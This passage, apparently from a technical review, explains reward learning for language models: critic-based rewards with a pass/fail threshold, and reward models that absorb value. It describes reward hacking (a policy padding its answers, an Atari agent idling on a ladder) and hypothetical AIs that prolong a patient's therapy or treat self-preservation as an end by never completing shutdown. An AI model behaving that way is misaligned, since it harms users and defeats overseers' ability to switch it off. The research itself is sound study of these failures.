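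This resembles the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found with reward models, but here the correction was partly at fault. The correction subtracted up to 0.108 from the reward for short answers and added up to 0.129 for long ones, so the policy could increase its reward by writing more. By step 250, a typical answer stated its result 68 times, up from about twice at the start, and 91 per cent of answers never finished their reasoning. The critic's average raw estimate stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate throughout, so an engineer who monitored only that gap would have missed the decline.

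#### Pass or fail

The version that worked turns the corrected estimate into a yes-or-no decision:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v(x,y) - b(\ell) > 0.5215\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the critic's estimate at the end of the answer and $b(\ell)$ is the correction for an answer of length $\ell$. The researchers set the correction and the threshold using 512 attempts that the verifier had checked, and the rule agreed with the verifier on 93.4 per cent of them. Once an answer passes the threshold, a higher estimate does not increase the reward, so the policy has much less to gain from changing the answer's length. Both the threshold and the length correction were necessary. With the threshold alone, answers still became 20 per cent shorter in 100 steps, and accuracy fell by about 4 points.

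Three runs with the full rule stayed stable for more than 300 steps. The most thoroughly tested run averaged 41.1 per cent on four sets of questions, compared with 41.8 for PPO with the verifier. But the starting policy had already scored 40.0. Because both methods improved on it so little, the result is weak evidence that a critic can replace a verifier over a long training run.

The rule also passed more answers than were correct, by 0.5 to 1 percentage points at first and by about 5 points at step 300. The critic still ranked answers about as well as before, but more wrong answers scored above the threshold. The gap was only 1.3 points in a run where the verifier judged a random half of the answers.

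A more extreme test limited training answers to 1,024 tokens, so that fewer than 1 per cent finished. The critic had been trained on much longer texts, and only 21 per cent of the answers it rated above the threshold were correct. Training on the critic's raw estimates raised the success rate on these short answers from 5.5 to 19.3 per cent, but accuracy with the normal length limit fell from 49.1 to 39.1 per cent. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, where about half the answers finished, the pass-or-fail rule worked about as well as PPO with the verifier.

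These results all come from one small model on mathematics problems. The method also saves less labelling and computing than its name suggests, because it requires training a critic first. That stage took 939 GPU hours, while each later run saved about 107 GPU hours compared with PPO. The stage also produced the policy from which every run started, so not all of that time is attributable to the critic.

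### When a reward model learns value

Conversely, a reward model can learn to predict future benefit instead of reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or dislike them and eat them for her health. If an assistant wrongly concludes that she likes them, it will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

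#### Three states

Marklund and colleagues use a small example to show how much harm this can do. An agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can move to a state that is only a means to the goal and has a reward of −1, and then to the goal itself, which has a large reward. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state. It can also stay in the common state or the means state indefinitely.

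Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100, and each attempt to leave the common state has a 1 in 100 chance of success. An agent that always tries to move spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the means and one at the goal. Its average reward is $99/102 \approx 0.97$ per step, the best possible. An agent that stays at the means gets −1 per step, the worst possible.

The means has a low reward but a high value because the goal comes next. The table gives each state's value under the best policy, relative to the common state. It also gives a mistaken reward made of 95 per cent true reward and 5 per cent value.

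| State | True reward | Value | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

Under the mistaken reward, the agent that keeps moving averages $(3.9 + 99.95)/102 \approx 1.02$ per step, while the agent that stays at the means gets 3.9. Training on this reward therefore produces the worst policy by the true reward, even though the mistaken reward is still far higher at the goal than at the means. With these numbers, mixing in just over 2 per cent of the value is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however small, has the same effect if the reward at the goal is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

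The example is so sensitive because the agent cannot return to the rewarding state often but can stay as long as it likes in a state with high value and low reward. The proof covers only this example. The researchers expect similar problems in more complex environments with these two features, but they say their exact definition of mixing is probably too strict to fit real reward models.

#### How human choices mix reward and value

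The usual way of learning a reward from comparisons assumes that people add up the rewards in each of two clips of behaviour and tend to choose the clip with the higher total. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) challenges this assumption with the example of a robot on a grid that earns a reward only when it reaches a treasure. If the robot doesn't reach the treasure in either clip, both totals are zero, so under this assumption people should have no preference. But they would probably choose the clip in which the robot gets closer.

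Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant under two conditions: people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends, and each comparison shows two possible next steps from the same state. In the three-state example, the learned reward for the means would be only about 2 points below that for the goal, and the agent would stay at the means.

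In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung instead of continuing to the key.

If the reward equals the value, the agent receives it again at every step, which encourages it to wait wherever the value is high. Potential-based shaping avoids this because, without discounting, an agent gets no shaping reward for staying where it is.

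A language model that gets one score per finished answer has little chance to collect the same reward repeatedly, but it has more chance over a long series of conversations. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose reward model learned from comparisons of professional therapists' transcripts. The reward model gives a high score for asking a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, because this is a good early step towards a cure. Since the rewards end when a cured patient stops coming, the AI therapist could collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever.

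They apply the same reasoning to shutdown. If people want an AI to switch itself off, and the reward model also rewards the steps that lead there, the AI may keep taking such steps without ever switching off. They describe such an AI as treating self-preservation as an end in itself, because staying on lets it collect that reward indefinitely.

Van Roy describes a remedy from his earlier work with Marklund, which is to learn a reward function and a value function from the same choices. Each clip's score is then the sum of its rewards plus the value of its last state:

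$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

A preference for clips that end at the top of the ladder can then raise $V$ for that state while leaving its reward at zero. Marklund and colleagues warn that perfectly separating reward from value may be too difficult. In the three-state example, even a small amount of value left in the reward would keep the agent at the means.
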